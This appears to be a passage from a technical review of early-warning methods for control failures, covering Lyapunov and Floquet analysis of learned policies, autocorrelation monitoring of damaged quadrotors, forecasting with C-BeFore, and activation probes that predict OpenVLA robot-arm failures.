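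In their test, a controller had to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. With the usual gravity of 10 and mass of 1.0, it succeeded, and the reported constant stayed small. With gravity raised to 15 and mass to 1.1, the pendulum kept swinging back and forth, and the constant spiked periodically.

This does not establish an early warning. The network computes *A* from the pendulum's current state, so when the swings repeat, any number derived from *A* must repeat too. The spikes accompanied oscillations that ordinary monitoring of the angle would also have detected, and Li and Maulik report no lead time.

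### Repeated motion

The matrix changes especially sharply during walking, because a walker tips forward and catches itself in every stride. Li and Maulik found that the spectral radius of their command matrix stayed well above 1 for most of an episode in which a simulated two-legged robot walked successfully. For a simulated humanoid, the radius repeatedly crossed 1 in both directions. A more useful test for a gait is whether a disturbance has shrunk after a whole stride.

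Floquet analysis does this by multiplying together all the matrices of one cycle. The eigenvalues of the product are the Floquet multipliers, and each multiplier λ has a Floquet exponent

$$\mu = \frac{\ln \lambda}{T}$$

where *T* is the length of the cycle. The alternation of *M*₁ and *M*₂ has a cycle of two steps and a largest multiplier of 4.49, so its exponent is 0.75 per step. A positive real part means growth from one cycle to the next, and a negative one means decay.

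For a walking robot, researchers usually compare snapshots taken at the same event in each stride, such as when a particular foot lands. The Poincaré return map is the rule that turns one snapshot into the next, and a perfectly regular gait gives the same snapshot every time. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) states that the gait is orbitally stable if and only if all eigenvalues of the linearized map have magnitudes below 1. "Orbitally" means that after a small push the robot returns to the same cycle, though perhaps slightly early or late.

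The map rarely has a formula. *ULT-model* (2024) computes the matrix for a one-legged hopping model numerically, using central differences, by shifting each variable slightly up and down, simulating until the next snapshot, and comparing the results.

Li and Maulik report Floquet exponents of 0 in all three latent directions for the run in which the pendulum balanced, and 0.96 and 0.02 ± 0.04*i* for the run in which it kept swinging. An exponent of 0.96 would mean that a disturbance grows by a factor of 2.6 per step.

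Neither result is easy to interpret. A balanced pendulum has no cycle to analyse, and the algorithm starts from an identity matrix, so it would return zeros if it never multiplied anything into that matrix. The 0.96 is hard to interpret because the controller turns its latent vector into a command at every step, clips that command to the permitted range and encodes it again. Disturbances therefore cannot build up as they would in the product of matrices. Li and Maulik also compute the exponents at the end of the episode, which is too late for a warning.

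### Lyapunov exponents of learned policies

Lyapunov exponents need no repeating cycle. Start two copies of a simulation in almost the same state, and let *d*ₜ be the distance between them after *t* steps. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which the logarithm of that distance grows:

$$\lambda = \lim_{t \to \infty} \, \lim_{d_0 \to 0} \, \frac{\ln (d_t / d_0)}{t}$$

If λ is negative, the copies converge. If it is positive, they separate exponentially until the distance is no longer small.

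*A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (Nasir and Zenati, 2025) defines the finite-time version over a fixed number of steps *T* as (1/*T*) ln ‖*J*‖, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the final state with respect to the starting state. The choice of *T* can change the sign. If *M*₁ acts at every step, the finite-time exponent is 0.75 over one step, almost exactly 0 over four and −0.32 over ten. As *T* grows, it approaches ln 0.5, or about −0.69.

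A high finite-time exponent can be desirable. Nasir and Zenati expect a safe policy to produce high values around obstacles, where it steers nearby paths away from danger. One of their scores averages the exponent over the safe positions next to an obstacle, and they treat a higher average as safer. They use maps of the exponent to check a policy before deployment.

In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) report the most direct measurements on learned policies. They trained policies with three algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) on seven simulated tasks, three times for each combination. For every policy, they took 20 starting states, shifted each state variable by 0.0001, and measured how the resulting differences changed over 1,000 steps, rescaling them every ten steps to keep them small.

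On the three simplest tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, while Dreamer V3 had slightly positive ones. On the four harder tasks, which involve a two-legged walker and a running "cheetah", all three algorithms had positive exponents. Dreamer V3's walking policy had an exponent of 0.161, so a tiny difference doubles about every four steps, yet its reward averaged 949 out of a possible 1,000.

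The policies could perform well because the motion was chaotic but bounded. A system has as many Lyapunov exponents as state variables, and in these tasks their sum was negative. Nearby trajectories separated but stayed within a limited region of possible states. A slightly different start changed the sequence of steps but did not necessarily cause a fall. In some examples, however, a minute change in the starting state greatly reduced the total reward.

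*Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (Talele and Byl, 2019) describes an even clearer case, a simulated two-legged robot that never settled into a repeating stride over 250 gait cycles on flat ground. There was therefore no cycle for Floquet analysis. The robot's motion looked chaotic, but it did not fall.

Talele and Byl estimated that the robot would fall after about 32 steps on average when a brief push of 1,000 newtons hit it in 60% of gait cycles, and after about 117 steps when pushes came in 20% of cycles. They also mapped states from which the chance of failure at the next transition exceeded 99%. Such a map is closer to a usable warning than an exponent is, but it is a tool for monitoring the observable state.

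Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, tried to make trained policies less chaotic. They picked the best of 128 simulated runs and trained the policy further to follow it, then measured the exponents from 100 starting states. These are their results for a simulated humanoid told to walk:

| Policy | Lyapunov exponent | Reward (maximum 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.1918 | 919.6 |
| SAC with further training | 0.0034 | 939.7 |
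| PPO | 0.0117 | 27.6 |
| PPO with further training | 0.0048 | 3.7 |

For SAC, the exponent fell by a factor of more than 50 and the reward rose slightly. Young and Pugeault show one example in which the original policy fell over and the retrained one stayed upright from the same starting position. This suggests that chaotic motion can contribute to falls. But PPO, another training algorithm, produced a policy that earned almost no reward, and its exponent was about a sixteenth of the successful SAC policy's. A humanoid lying on the floor can be very stable, so a low exponent does not mean that the robot is performing its task.

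None of these studies tested a Lyapunov exponent as a live warning. Young and Pugeault's figures are averages over long simulated runs from many starting states, so they describe the policy as a whole, not its condition at a given moment. A live warning would need a finite-time exponent, computed from the robot's current state with a model that runs faster than real time.

Chaos also limits how far ahead such a model can predict. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the Lyapunov time, 1/λ, as a rough prediction horizon. This is the time in which a small error grows by a factor of *e*. For Dreamer V3's walking policy, it is about six steps, so a sensor ten times as accurate would extend an exact forecast by only about 14 steps. A fall may be predictable further ahead than the exact motion, since many slightly different motions can end in the same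 fall.

### The frequencies in the commands

"Spectrum" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A matrix's eigenvalue spectrum describes how disturbances grow or shrink, while a recorded signal's frequency spectrum describes how much of its power lies at each frequency. In a linear system, an eigenvalue's angle in the complex plane gives the frequency of an oscillation, and its absolute value determines whether the oscillation grows. A peak in the frequency spectrum of the commands shows only the frequency, so it could come from a healthy stride or a dangerous wobble.

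Spectral entropy reduces the frequency spectrum to one number. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the power at frequency *i*, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

It is 0 when all the power is at one frequency and highest when every frequency has the same share. Calculating it requires only the commands, not a model of the robot or access to the network's activations.

In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) tested whether regular commands are a sign that a policy can cope with slow and noisy actuators. They trained a simulated two-legged walker with different penalties on abrupt commands and saved policies at several stages. After running each policy three times under normal conditions, they kept those that completed at least two runs and earned at least 90% of the best reward. They then used each of several rules to pick one policy from the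 same set, and ran the chosen policies with delayed, sometimes noisy actuators.

| Rule for choosing a policy | Mean reward per step | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral entropy of commands | 4.480 | 97.5% |
| Random choice among eligible policies | 4.286 | 90.9% |
| Highest reward under normal conditions | 4.005 | 80.0% |
| Smallest changes between commands | 2.999 | 47.5% |

Spectral entropy did best among the rules that used only normal runs. Choosing the policy with the highest normal reward was worse than choosing at random, and choosing the one with the smoothest commands was worse still. A regular rhythm is evidently a different property from small changes between steps. However, Karlov and Kravatskiy evaluated the rules on only four independent training runs, so each percentage reflects at most four choices by a rule, and spectral entropy's lead over random choice could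 be partly luck.

The experiment uses spectral entropy to select a policy before deployment, not to predict when a crash will happen. A monitor that used it as an alarm would have to recompute it during operation and detect a change early enough to give warning. The recordings were 2,048 steps long, or about 41 seconds for a controller running at 50 hertz. With a shorter window, the monitor could respond faster, but the spectrum would be less precise.

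### Stable commands and an unstable robot

A model of how commands evolve describes only part of the closed loop. To see what it omits, let the first error below belong to the robot's body and the second to its command:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 1 \\ -c & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Without control, the body's error grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. A deviation in the command carries over to the next command by a factor of 0.5, and *c* is how strongly the controller corrects the body's error. If *c* is 0.05, the spectral radius of the whole matrix is 1.12 and the robot drifts away. If *c* is 0.2, the radius is 0.89 and the robot recovers. An analysis of the command alone would give a spectral radius of 0.5 in both cases.

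The command part can also look unstable on its own when the whole loop is stable. If the 1.2 is changed to 0.5 and the original 0.5 to 1.1, with *c* still at 0.2, the whole loop has a spectral radius of 0.87.

Li and Maulik's matrix depends on the robot's state, so their controller can respond to errors. But they hold that state fixed when they compute eigenvalues, which leaves out the effect that *c* represents. They acknowledge that stable latent commands do not guarantee a stable robot, and that a policy can issue smooth commands that are wrong for the situation. For walking, they suggest tracking whether the spectral radius moves steadily further above 1 over consecutive steps, which might distinguish ordinary corrections from a real failure, but they leave that test to future work.

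Analysing the whole loop is possible in principle. Apkarian and Noll (2019), in *Optimizing the Kreiss constant*, even design feedback that reduces temporary growth in the closed loop. But these calculations need an accurate model of the body, and a damaged propeller or worn joint makes the existing model inaccurate.

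## Slow recovery as a sign of lost stability margin

A damaged drone no longer matches the model that engineers would need to calculate its stability margin. But sensor noise and turbulence constantly disturb the drone, so a monitor can estimate from recordings how quickly it recovers. If recovery becomes slower, the margin has probably shrunk, even if the drone still follows its path. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos et al.) describes the same slowing as the general mechanism behind early warnings of tipping points, the thresholds at which a system such as an ecosystem changes abruptly.

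### From recovery speed to a number

Take the loop with a single error from the first section and add a random push at each step:

$$x(k+1) = \varphi \, x(k) + \varepsilon(k)$$

Here *x* is the error, φ is the multiplier, between 0 and 1, and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent from one step to the next. Each step multiplies the variance of the error by φ² and adds σ². In the long run the variance *V* settles where these two effects balance, so *V* = φ²*V* + σ², which gives

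$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\varphi^2}$$

The lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) is the correlation of a signal with itself one sample earlier. We can find it by multiplying both sides of the first equation by *x*(*k*) and taking the average. The noise term averages to zero because the new push is unrelated to the current error, so the average of *x*(*k*+1)*x*(*k*) is φ*V*. Dividing by *V* gives AC1 = φ.

The variance is about twice that of the noise when φ = 0.7 and about ten times that of the noise when φ = 0.95. Both AC1 and the variance therefore rise as the loop approaches instability. Stronger noise also raises the variance but not AC1. Van Beers and colleagues prefer AC1 because its range is fixed, so it never exceeds 1, and because its behaviour near instability is more predictable.

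AC1 does depend on whether successive pushes are correlated, as they are in a gust of wind. If the pushes have autocorrelation ρ, the AC1 of the error is (φ + ρ)/(1 + φρ). With φ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5, the AC1 is 0.89, which looks like a large loss of margin even though the loop has not changed.

Oscillations also make AC1 harder to interpret. When a pair of complex eigenvalues with absolute value *r* and angle θ governs the error, AC1 is 2*r* cos θ/(1 + *r*²). For an oscillation that takes ten samples per cycle, AC1 rises only from 0.79 at *r* = 0.8 to 0.81 at the stability limit, *r* = 1. In a real recording, AC1 may still rise clearly before an oscillation grows out of control, because the oscillation gradually outweighs faster noise. But that rise reflects a change in the signal's mix of frequencies, which can have other causes.

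Van Beers and colleagues describe how to monitor AC1 in control systems. The monitor needs a signal that reflects the controller's effort, such as motor force or rotor speed. It subtracts a moving average to remove slow, deliberate changes (detrending), then computes AC1 over a sliding window of the remaining signal. If the sampling rate is *F*ₛ and the frequencies of interest lie above *F*ₘ, the moving average should cover at most *F*ₛ/(4*F*ₘ) samples, and the AC1 window should cover at least eight times as many. For rotor speeds sampled at 500 hertz and frequencies above 20 hertz, this gives 6 and 48 samples, so the AC1 window lasts about a tenth of a second.

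Detrending changes the result, however. If the monitor subtracts the average of the latest three samples from the error in the simple loop, AC1 is about 0.24 for φ = 0.7, 0.37 for φ = 0.95, and only 0.4 even at φ = 1. A measured AC1 is therefore meaningful only when compared with AC1 from a healthy machine at the same sampling rate and with the same filters and windows, and is not an estimate of φ.

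### Flights with damaged propellers

In the largest test, Van Beers and colleagues flew a 494-gram quadrotor 247 times for about a minute each, either undamaged or with one propeller trimmed to create 10% or 15% damage. The drone hovered, flew circles or followed the corners of a box, sometimes in wind from a large fan.

A damaged blade produces less thrust and makes the drone vibrate. This drone's controller uses an accelerometer, which picks up the vibration and causes the controller to overcorrect. The preprint of *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple simulated loop to illustrate how such faults combine. The loop stays stable with either a slight actuator delay or a resonating sensor, but becomes unstable with both.

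The preprint also compares AC1 with the disk margin, a standard measure of how much a loop's gain and delay can vary before it becomes unstable. As van Beers and colleagues raised the gain of another simulated controller in steps, AC1 rose and the disk margin shrank. They report a margin of zero at a gain of 3, but the loop becomes unstable only above 4.59, so the reported value cannot be exact.

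For the real flights, they computed the AC1 of each rotor's speed in sliding 0.6-second windows and took the median for each rotor and flight. They then used the probability of superiority, which equals the AUROC, to measure how well these medians separate damaged flights from healthy ones.

| Position of the damaged rotor | 10% damage | 15% damage |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Front | 0.54 | 0.70 |
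| Rear | 0.64 | 0.83 |

At 15% damage, the separation is useful. At 10%, it is slight, and for the front rotors it is not statistically significant. Rear damage probably matters more because the battery sits at the back and the rear rotors have to work harder. (For the comparison of rear and front at 15% damage, the text gives a p-value of 0.001 and the table 0.010. The test statistic of 2.35 fits the table.)

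The data contain 50 healthy flights, 105 with 10% damage and 92 with 15%. Each damaged drone had only one damaged rotor, which accounted for most of the rise, so a monitor that used the highest of the four rotor values might do better. The statistical tests treat the four medians from one flight as independent, although the rotors share a body and a controller, so the published intervals are probably too narrow.

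The shift in AC1 was also small, about 0.006 at 10% damage and 0.027 at 15%, compared with a healthy level near 0.5. An AC1 estimate from a single window of 300 samples has a standard error of roughly 0.05, which is larger than either shift, so a monitor would have to combine many windows to detect such damage reliably. Combining windows may be good enough for deciding whether a drone needs maintenance before its next flight, but a monitor that must respond within a second needs a much stronger signal. Van Beers and colleagues found brief periods of very high AC1 during aggressive manoeuvres, but they did not test them as alarms.

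Van Beers and colleagues had difficulty distinguishing the effect of 10% damage from that of wind, but at 15% damage the AC1 values were nearly the same with and without wind.

None of the 247 flights ended in a crash, so this experiment does not measure the warning's lead time. Some combinations of damage and manoeuvre led to frequent flyaways, in which the rotor speeds oscillate violently and the drone climbs out of control. The data exclude those flights. The drone also never flew the largest box at 15% damage. These omissions may make the difference between healthy and damaged drones look smaller than it is.

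A second drone provides some evidence that AC1 reflects the stability of the whole loop and not just the vibration of a damaged blade. It had the same frame and propeller size as the first drone but ran different software, Betaflight, which relies less on the accelerometer. It could hover with 55% blade damage, whereas the first drone lost control at 30%. Over 120 hovering flights, its AC1 also rose with damage, but in keeping with its higher tolerance. The evidence is limited because the drones also differed in weight and motors.

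### Where the path looks normal and AC1 rises

In simulation, researchers can reduce the stability margin directly, as van Beers and colleagues did with the pole on a cart. In those runs, 100 at each setting, the median AC1 rose with the toppling force:

| Toppling force | Mean angle error (radians) | Median AC1 | Runs in which the pole fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × normal | 0.0029 | 0.73 | 0 |
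| Normal | 0.0024 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 2 × normal | 0.0028 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 2.5 × normal | 0.0103 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 3 × normal | 0.544 | – | 98 |

At forces up to twice normal, AC1 rises while the angle error, a simple measure of the state, shows no steady trend, so AC1 has an advantage in that range.

The size of that advantage is uncertain. A second experiment included the same cart with the same normal force, but its median AC1 was 0.71 instead of 0.74. The cart started at its target position in the second experiment and 10 centimetres away in the first. This difference may therefore shift AC1 by 0.03, which is more than half the effect of doubling the force.

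The second experiment also shows that the same AC1 can occur at different distances from failure. Van Beers and colleagues made the cart lighter, so that the controller had to react faster than its update rate and actuator allowed. With a cart of 0.2 kilograms, the median AC1 was 0.79, the mean angle error was 0.018 radians, and one run in 100 failed. The normal cart under twice the toppling force also had an AC1 of 0.79, but its error was less than a sixth as large and no run failed. At 0.1 kilograms, every run with noise failed, within 0.6 seconds on average, although the same cart kept the pole upright without noise.

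For a drone, the most useful result would be a warning during an easy flight that a harder one is dangerous. In simulation, a quadrotor's AC1 while hovering gave such a warning, because it rose with the severity of a fault that weakened one rotor. The quadrotor could still hover after that rotor had lost 90% of its thrust effectiveness (the thrust it produces at a given speed), but with an 80% loss it lost control in every attempt to fly a figure of eight.

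The real drone was far more fragile than the simulated one. Van Beers and colleagues attribute this to vibrations that the simulator leaves out. With a 21.5% loss in one rotor, three of five figure-of-eight flights crashed, and the other two had repeated flyaways. Hovering flights with the same damage had a higher AC1 than healthy ones, which was a warning sign. With a 14.5% loss, the drone followed the figure of eight well, but its AC1 during that manoeuvre was higher than without damage. Its hovering flights showed no apparent difference from healthy ones, so a hover test would have missed the loss of margin at this level, although the drone had not yet failed. Each comparison had only five flights per condition, so it is unclear how much damage a hover test can miss.

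Average rotor speed, a simpler measure from the same sensor, would have detected the 14.5% thrust loss that AC1 missed. Van Beers and colleagues estimated that loss from how much faster the damaged rotor had to spin to keep the drone hovering. AC1 may still add something, since a faster rotor does not by itself mean that the loop is close to instability, but a fair test would compare it with average rotor speed.

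### From a smaller margin to a time of failure

A smaller margin does not determine when a crash will happen. A drone with almost no margin might hover for ten minutes in still air and lose control in its first sharp turn. Van Beers and colleagues say that their propeller indicator does not directly give the distance to the critical threshold. Masuda (2026) also writes in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* that such signals still have limited ability to forecast when a transition will happen.

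C-BeFore, the Cascaded Bayesian Forecaster of van Beers and colleagues, nevertheless attempts a forecast in seconds. Its main test data come from small drones commanded to spin around their vertical axis at up to 2,000 degrees per second. Because the motors respond with a delay, the spin causes roll and pitch oscillations that grow until the drone tips past 90°, which counts as loss of control.

C-BeFore combines the four rotor speeds into three signals, one each for roll, pitch and yaw (rotation about the vertical axis). It computes the AC1 of each signal over a tenth of a second and collects the recent values. It then computes the Wasserstein distance between their distribution and each of two reference distributions, one for healthy flight and one for loss of control. This distance is roughly the average amount the values of one distribution would have to move to produce the other.

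If the distances are *W*ₙ to the healthy reference and *W*ₗ to the loss-of-control reference, the similarity to loss of control is

$$\Phi_L = 1 - \frac{W_L}{W_L + W_N}$$

C-BeFore takes the median of the recent positive AC1 values as a prior probability *P* of loss of control and updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$P(L \mid \text{data}) = \frac{P\,\Phi_L}{P\,\Phi_L + (1-P)(1-\Phi_L)}$$

For example, if the median AC1 is 0.8, which is 0.3 from the healthy reference and 0.1 from the other reference, Φₗ is 0.75 and the updated probability is 0.92. The detector averages the updated probabilities for the three signals and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold of 0.88 or 0.89, depending on the drone.

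C-BeFore predicts the time until loss of control by running this detector with three window lengths, which are 0.3, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds for the CineGo, a 265-gram drone. The detector with the shortest window should react first because that window fills with abnormal values sooner. The method treats an alarm from the 1.5-second detector as the moment of loss of control and uses the two shorter ones to predict it. When the 0.3-second detector reacts, C-BeFore provisionally forecasts loss of control in 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 seconds. If the trend is steady, the 1.0-second detector reacts 0.7 seconds later. If it reacts sooner, the trend is accelerating, and C-BeFore gives the first forecast less weight.

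C-BeFore estimates the time remaining before loss of control once the 1.0-second detector has reacted. Van Beers and colleagues note that this estimate cannot exceed the difference between the two longest windows, which is 0.5 seconds here. Their headline figure of "up to 0.9 seconds" is therefore probably the time between the earliest warning and loss of control. For these windows, their formula gives a first estimate between about 0.33 and 0.5 seconds however the trend develops, so the estimate is closer to a fixed value assigned after an alarm than to a measurement of the time remaining.

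### How well C-BeFore detected loss of control

Van Beers and colleagues compared C-BeFore with recurrent neural networks, which keep information from one step to the next. Altena, van Beers and de Visser had trained these networks in 2023 to predict the same kind of failure from onboard sensors. The test drone, the 56-gram DataCan75, lost control in 49 flights and flew normally in 6. BiLSTM, LSTM, CNN-LSTM and GRU are types of recurrent network. A premature alarm is one that came before the dangerous spin started.

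| Forecaster | Failures correctly detected (of 49) | Premature alarms (of 49) | False alarms in normal flights (of 6) | Forecast error in seconds: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 40 | 9 | 2 | 0.39 (0.71) |
| LSTM | 41 | 8 | 6 | 0.35 (0.65) |
| CNN-LSTM | 43 | 6 | 4 | 0.25 (0.83) |
| GRU | 17 | 32 | 2 | 0.13 (0.50) |
| C-BeFore | 48 | 1 | 1 | −0.03 (0.52) |

C-BeFore was the best detector in this comparison. Its average forecast was about 0.44 seconds. The networks gave longer forecasts but many more premature alarms. C-BeFore's timing was imprecise, however. Its errors averaged close to zero, but their standard deviation was 0.52 seconds, which is larger than the average forecast.

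The comparison may also favour C-BeFore. Van Beers and colleagues chose its windows and threshold by searching over many settings, and they describe no separate flights for testing those choices. But they also picked each network's best training run by its classification results, so the networks benefited from some selection as well. One false alarm in six normal flights is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from below 1% to 64%.

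On the CineGo, C-BeFore detected all 34 losses of control before they happened and raised false alarms in 2 of 11 normal flights. On average, the alarms came before the drone's tilt exceeded 40°, and three quarters of them came below 50°. Normal flights routinely exceeded 70°, so a tilt monitor would need a limit above that to avoid interrupting them, and C-BeFore reacted well before the drone reached such angles.

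However, tilt alone is a weak baseline. The roll and pitch oscillations might have been visible earlier in the gyroscope data, but van Beers and colleagues did not test a monitor for them. The normal flights also did not include fast spins without a loss of control, and the researchers had removed flights in which the drone spun but crashed before reaching 90° of tilt. The data therefore do not fully show whether the detector responds to instability or to fast spinning.

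Van Beers and colleagues also tested whether C-BeFore needs recordings of failures. Instead of measuring AC1 at loss of control, they assumed that it would lie between 0.9 and 1.0. This version also detected all 34 failures, though slightly later, with the same two false alarms. It still relied partly on failure data, because it kept the windows and threshold from the CineGo search. They acknowledge that choosing useful windows requires knowing roughly how fast the failure develops.

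They then applied this version to flyaways on two other drones that involved no fast spin. It detected all four flyaways on each drone. On the first, which a pilot flew outdoors, it also raised an alarm in the only normal flight, after the rotor speeds had begun to oscillate worryingly. That alarm was a false forecast of a crash but may have been a correct warning of reduced margin. On the second drone, it correctly raised no alarm in 12 of 13 normal flights. Van Beers and colleagues supplied healthy reference data for both drones and changed the detrending and AC1 windows for the second, although they describe the transfer as needing no new settings.

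The forecast times did not transfer. They were off by an average of about 3.1 seconds on the first drone and 0.7 on the second, and both errors are larger than the longest forecast C-BeFore can give. Nobody used the forecasts to trigger a recovery, so the usable lead time is unknown. Van Beers and colleagues argue that 0.44 seconds is enough because the flight controller runs 4,000 times a second, but the time a drone needs to recover also depends on its motors, height and rotation speed.

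### False rises and silent failures

Ecologists and statisticians have criticized these signals for more than a decade. Proverbio, Skupin and Gonçalves (2023), in *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions*, mention that the signals perform poorly in some systems and that researchers still debate whether they can be extracted from real data. Several of the criticisms apply to drones.

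Sudden faults give no such signal, and fast but gradual changes are also hard to detect. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* reports that most indicators in European countries fell before that wave instead of rising as expected. In simulations, the signals became less reliable when the system had too little time to settle after the first wave and conditions then changed quickly. A similar problem could arise when a drone recovers from one manoeuvre and immediately enters another.

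A system can also fail by chance while its stability stays the same. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated populations with constant birth and death rules that would die out if they fell below a threshold. They selected 266 that had collapsed by chance and found that variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before each collapse, although the populations' stability had not changed.

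A stable system pulls errors back, so a chance escape has to happen quickly, through a run of pushes in the same direction. Such a run looks strongly autocorrelated and increases the variance. A researcher who collects only past collapses will therefore find apparent warnings in many cases, even if the signal could not have predicted any of them.

Another ecologist, Drake, suggested using this rise to predict chance collapses. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, replied that the same rise comes before any large excursion. They found it even in a system with a single stable state, which had no other state to collapse into. A strong gust that briefly tips a healthy drone could raise AC1 in the same way.

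The propeller experiment largely avoids this problem, because van Beers and colleagues set the damage in advance and compared repeated flights at each level. Boettiger and Hastings say that experiments with replicates avoid the fallacy. The eight flyaways are weaker evidence, because they happened during other flights and the researchers analysed them afterwards, but the normal flights of the same drones provide at least a small comparison.

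Monitoring the wrong signal can hide a loss of stability. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found ecological models in which the usual warning signs do not appear before a collapse, and they traced this to the directions of the eigenvectors. The matrix for tilt and drift in the first section has the same property. When the link between the two errors strengthens from 0.05 to 0.09, the multiplier of their sum rises from 0.95 to 0.99, close to instability, but the multiplier of their difference falls from 0.85 to 0.81. A monitor that recorded only the difference would show recovery getting faster.

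Van Beers and colleagues address this problem by recording rotor speeds, which should reflect instabilities that the controller drives because the rotors sit between the controller and the drone's body. This choice is sensible for a quadrotor, but they say finding informative variables is still an open problem for many other systems.

Noise causes both missed warnings and false alarms. Boettiger's blog post *prosecutors fallacy* (2012) cites work by Peretti and Munch in which ordinary noise levels hid a real approach to a transition. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always produce the signals without having a critical transition. A high AC1 on its own is therefore weak evidence of danger.

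The results also depend on the window lengths. In the propeller study, van Beers and colleagues varied the moving average from 3 to 25 samples and the AC1 window from 50 to 1,500. The effect of 15% damage remained statistically significant for most settings, but it weakened as the AC1 window grew, because the relevant drone motions are fast. Across their studies, they used AC1 windows of 25, 48, 50 and 300 samples on real drones. When there are few failures, researchers could easily find a setting that works by chance, so they should fix the window lengths before looking at the test flights.

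Finally, the monitor needs a healthy reference. If a drone is built with a bad motor, a baseline taken from its first flights will include the fault. Van Beers and colleagues point out that a system already close to instability may fail before AC1 changes noticeably. One of their own reference flights may have had a mild fault, since the rear left motor ran 5 °C warmer than the others. Comparing several drones of the same model would help find such faults.

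### What changes with a learned controller

All these flights and simulations used conventional controllers. The cart used model predictive control, which plans commands with an explicit model of the cart and pole. The drones used either Betaflight or INDI, a method that corrects commands using measured accelerations. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of AC1 as a failure warning for a learned controller.

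The closest use of critical slowing down in machine learning is in *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026), which applies a network pretrained on fusion-plasma data to power grids. The slowing-down signal helps decide which of the network's predictions to trust, but the network does not control the grid.

A hovering drone flown by a neural network should be a good candidate for such a test because it stays near a steady state. But a network with memory may adapt to the damage, as the one by Eschmann and colleagues adapted to extra weight. AC1 might then rise after a blade chips and fall as the network compensates, and the fall could reflect either a real recovery of margin or just a different pattern of commands. Policies that sample commands from a distribution also add noise to the command signal, which lowers the measured AC1 if the noise is independent from step to step. Rotor speeds would be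 a better signal to monitor because they smooth out part of this noise.

AC1 is harder to use for walking, because a robot's commands repeat with each stride and AC1 would mostly reflect that rhythm. Subtracting a moving average would not fully remove the rhythm. Sampling once per stride, at the same point in each, would remove it, but at two strides a second a window of 50 samples would last 25 seconds. The walking policies with positive Lyapunov exponents also never settle into a regular cycle, so there may be no steady motion to recover to.

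The simplest first test would repeat the propeller flights with a learned and a conventional controller on the same drone. Researchers would need to fly each controller until it fails, include the crashes in the data, and set all alarm thresholds using separate healthy flights.

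## Hidden activations and action uncertainty in robot policies

A camera-guided robot arm can fail without losing stability, as in the *LIBERO-PRO* test in which the arm reached for salad dressing that was not there. Some failed runs are even unusually steady. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) report in *SAFE* that OpenVLA, a VLA with seven billion parameters, froze or shook around one position in most of its failed runs on simulated table-top tasks. When the arm freezes, the policy keeps receiving nearly the same image and outputting nearly the same command, so the loop has settled into a steady state in the wrong place, and its recovery speed would probably look normal.

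Stability theory predicts that AC1 will rise before certain failures, but it makes no such prediction for a missed grasp, so researchers have to find the warning pattern in data. They can train a detector on recorded failures, measure how much the current situation differs from those in successful runs, or check how much the policy's possible actions vary. Any of these signals might change before the arm makes its mistake, or only after the mistake has changed the camera images.

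### A probe on one layer of OpenVLA

Mahato and Ren looked for warning signs of failure in OpenVLA's activations. They used a version of the model fine-tuned on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, and ran it 20 times on each of five tasks without changing its weights. OpenVLA computes each action in several passes through its 32 layers. On the last pass, they recorded the activations inside one layer, which gave them one vector per step. They could record only one layer at a time, so they repeated the runs for layers 8, 10 and 16.

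The researchers covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle to cause failures, which reduced the number of successful runs from 57 to 17 out of 100. A program then dated each failure to the first moment when the arm grasped the wrong object, dropped an object or stopped making progress, or to the time limit if none of these happened. The probe had to recognize the last steps before that moment.

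The probe is a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

$$r_t = \sigma\!\left(w^\top \frac{h_t - m}{s} + b\right)$$

Here *h*ₜ is the list of activations at step *t*, *m* and *s* are the mean and spread of each activation in the training data, *w* and *b* are the learned weights, and σ is an S-shaped function. A simpler monitor averages the activations of failed runs and successful runs separately, then measures how far the current activations lie along the direction from one average to the other.

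Mahato and Ren compared both with action disagreement, which uses no activations. It shifts the current image slightly in several random ways, lets the policy choose an action for each copy, and measures how much the actions vary. The results below rank steps within failed runs with the rectangle, using the last 15 steps before each failure as the target:

| Monitor | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
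| Logistic probe, layer 8 | 0.952 | 0.229 |
| Logistic probe, layer 10 | 0.801 | 0.092 |
| Logistic probe, layer 16 | 0.972 | 0.352 |
| Difference of averages, layer 16 | 0.654 | 0.057 |
| Action disagreement | 0.496 | – |

Chance AUPRC is probably about 0.03, because at most 16 of the several hundred steps in each failed run count as positive. The layer-16 probe is therefore far better than chance, while action disagreement is no better than chance. Action disagreement may fail because the policy gives a stuck arm the same wrong command for every slightly shifted image.

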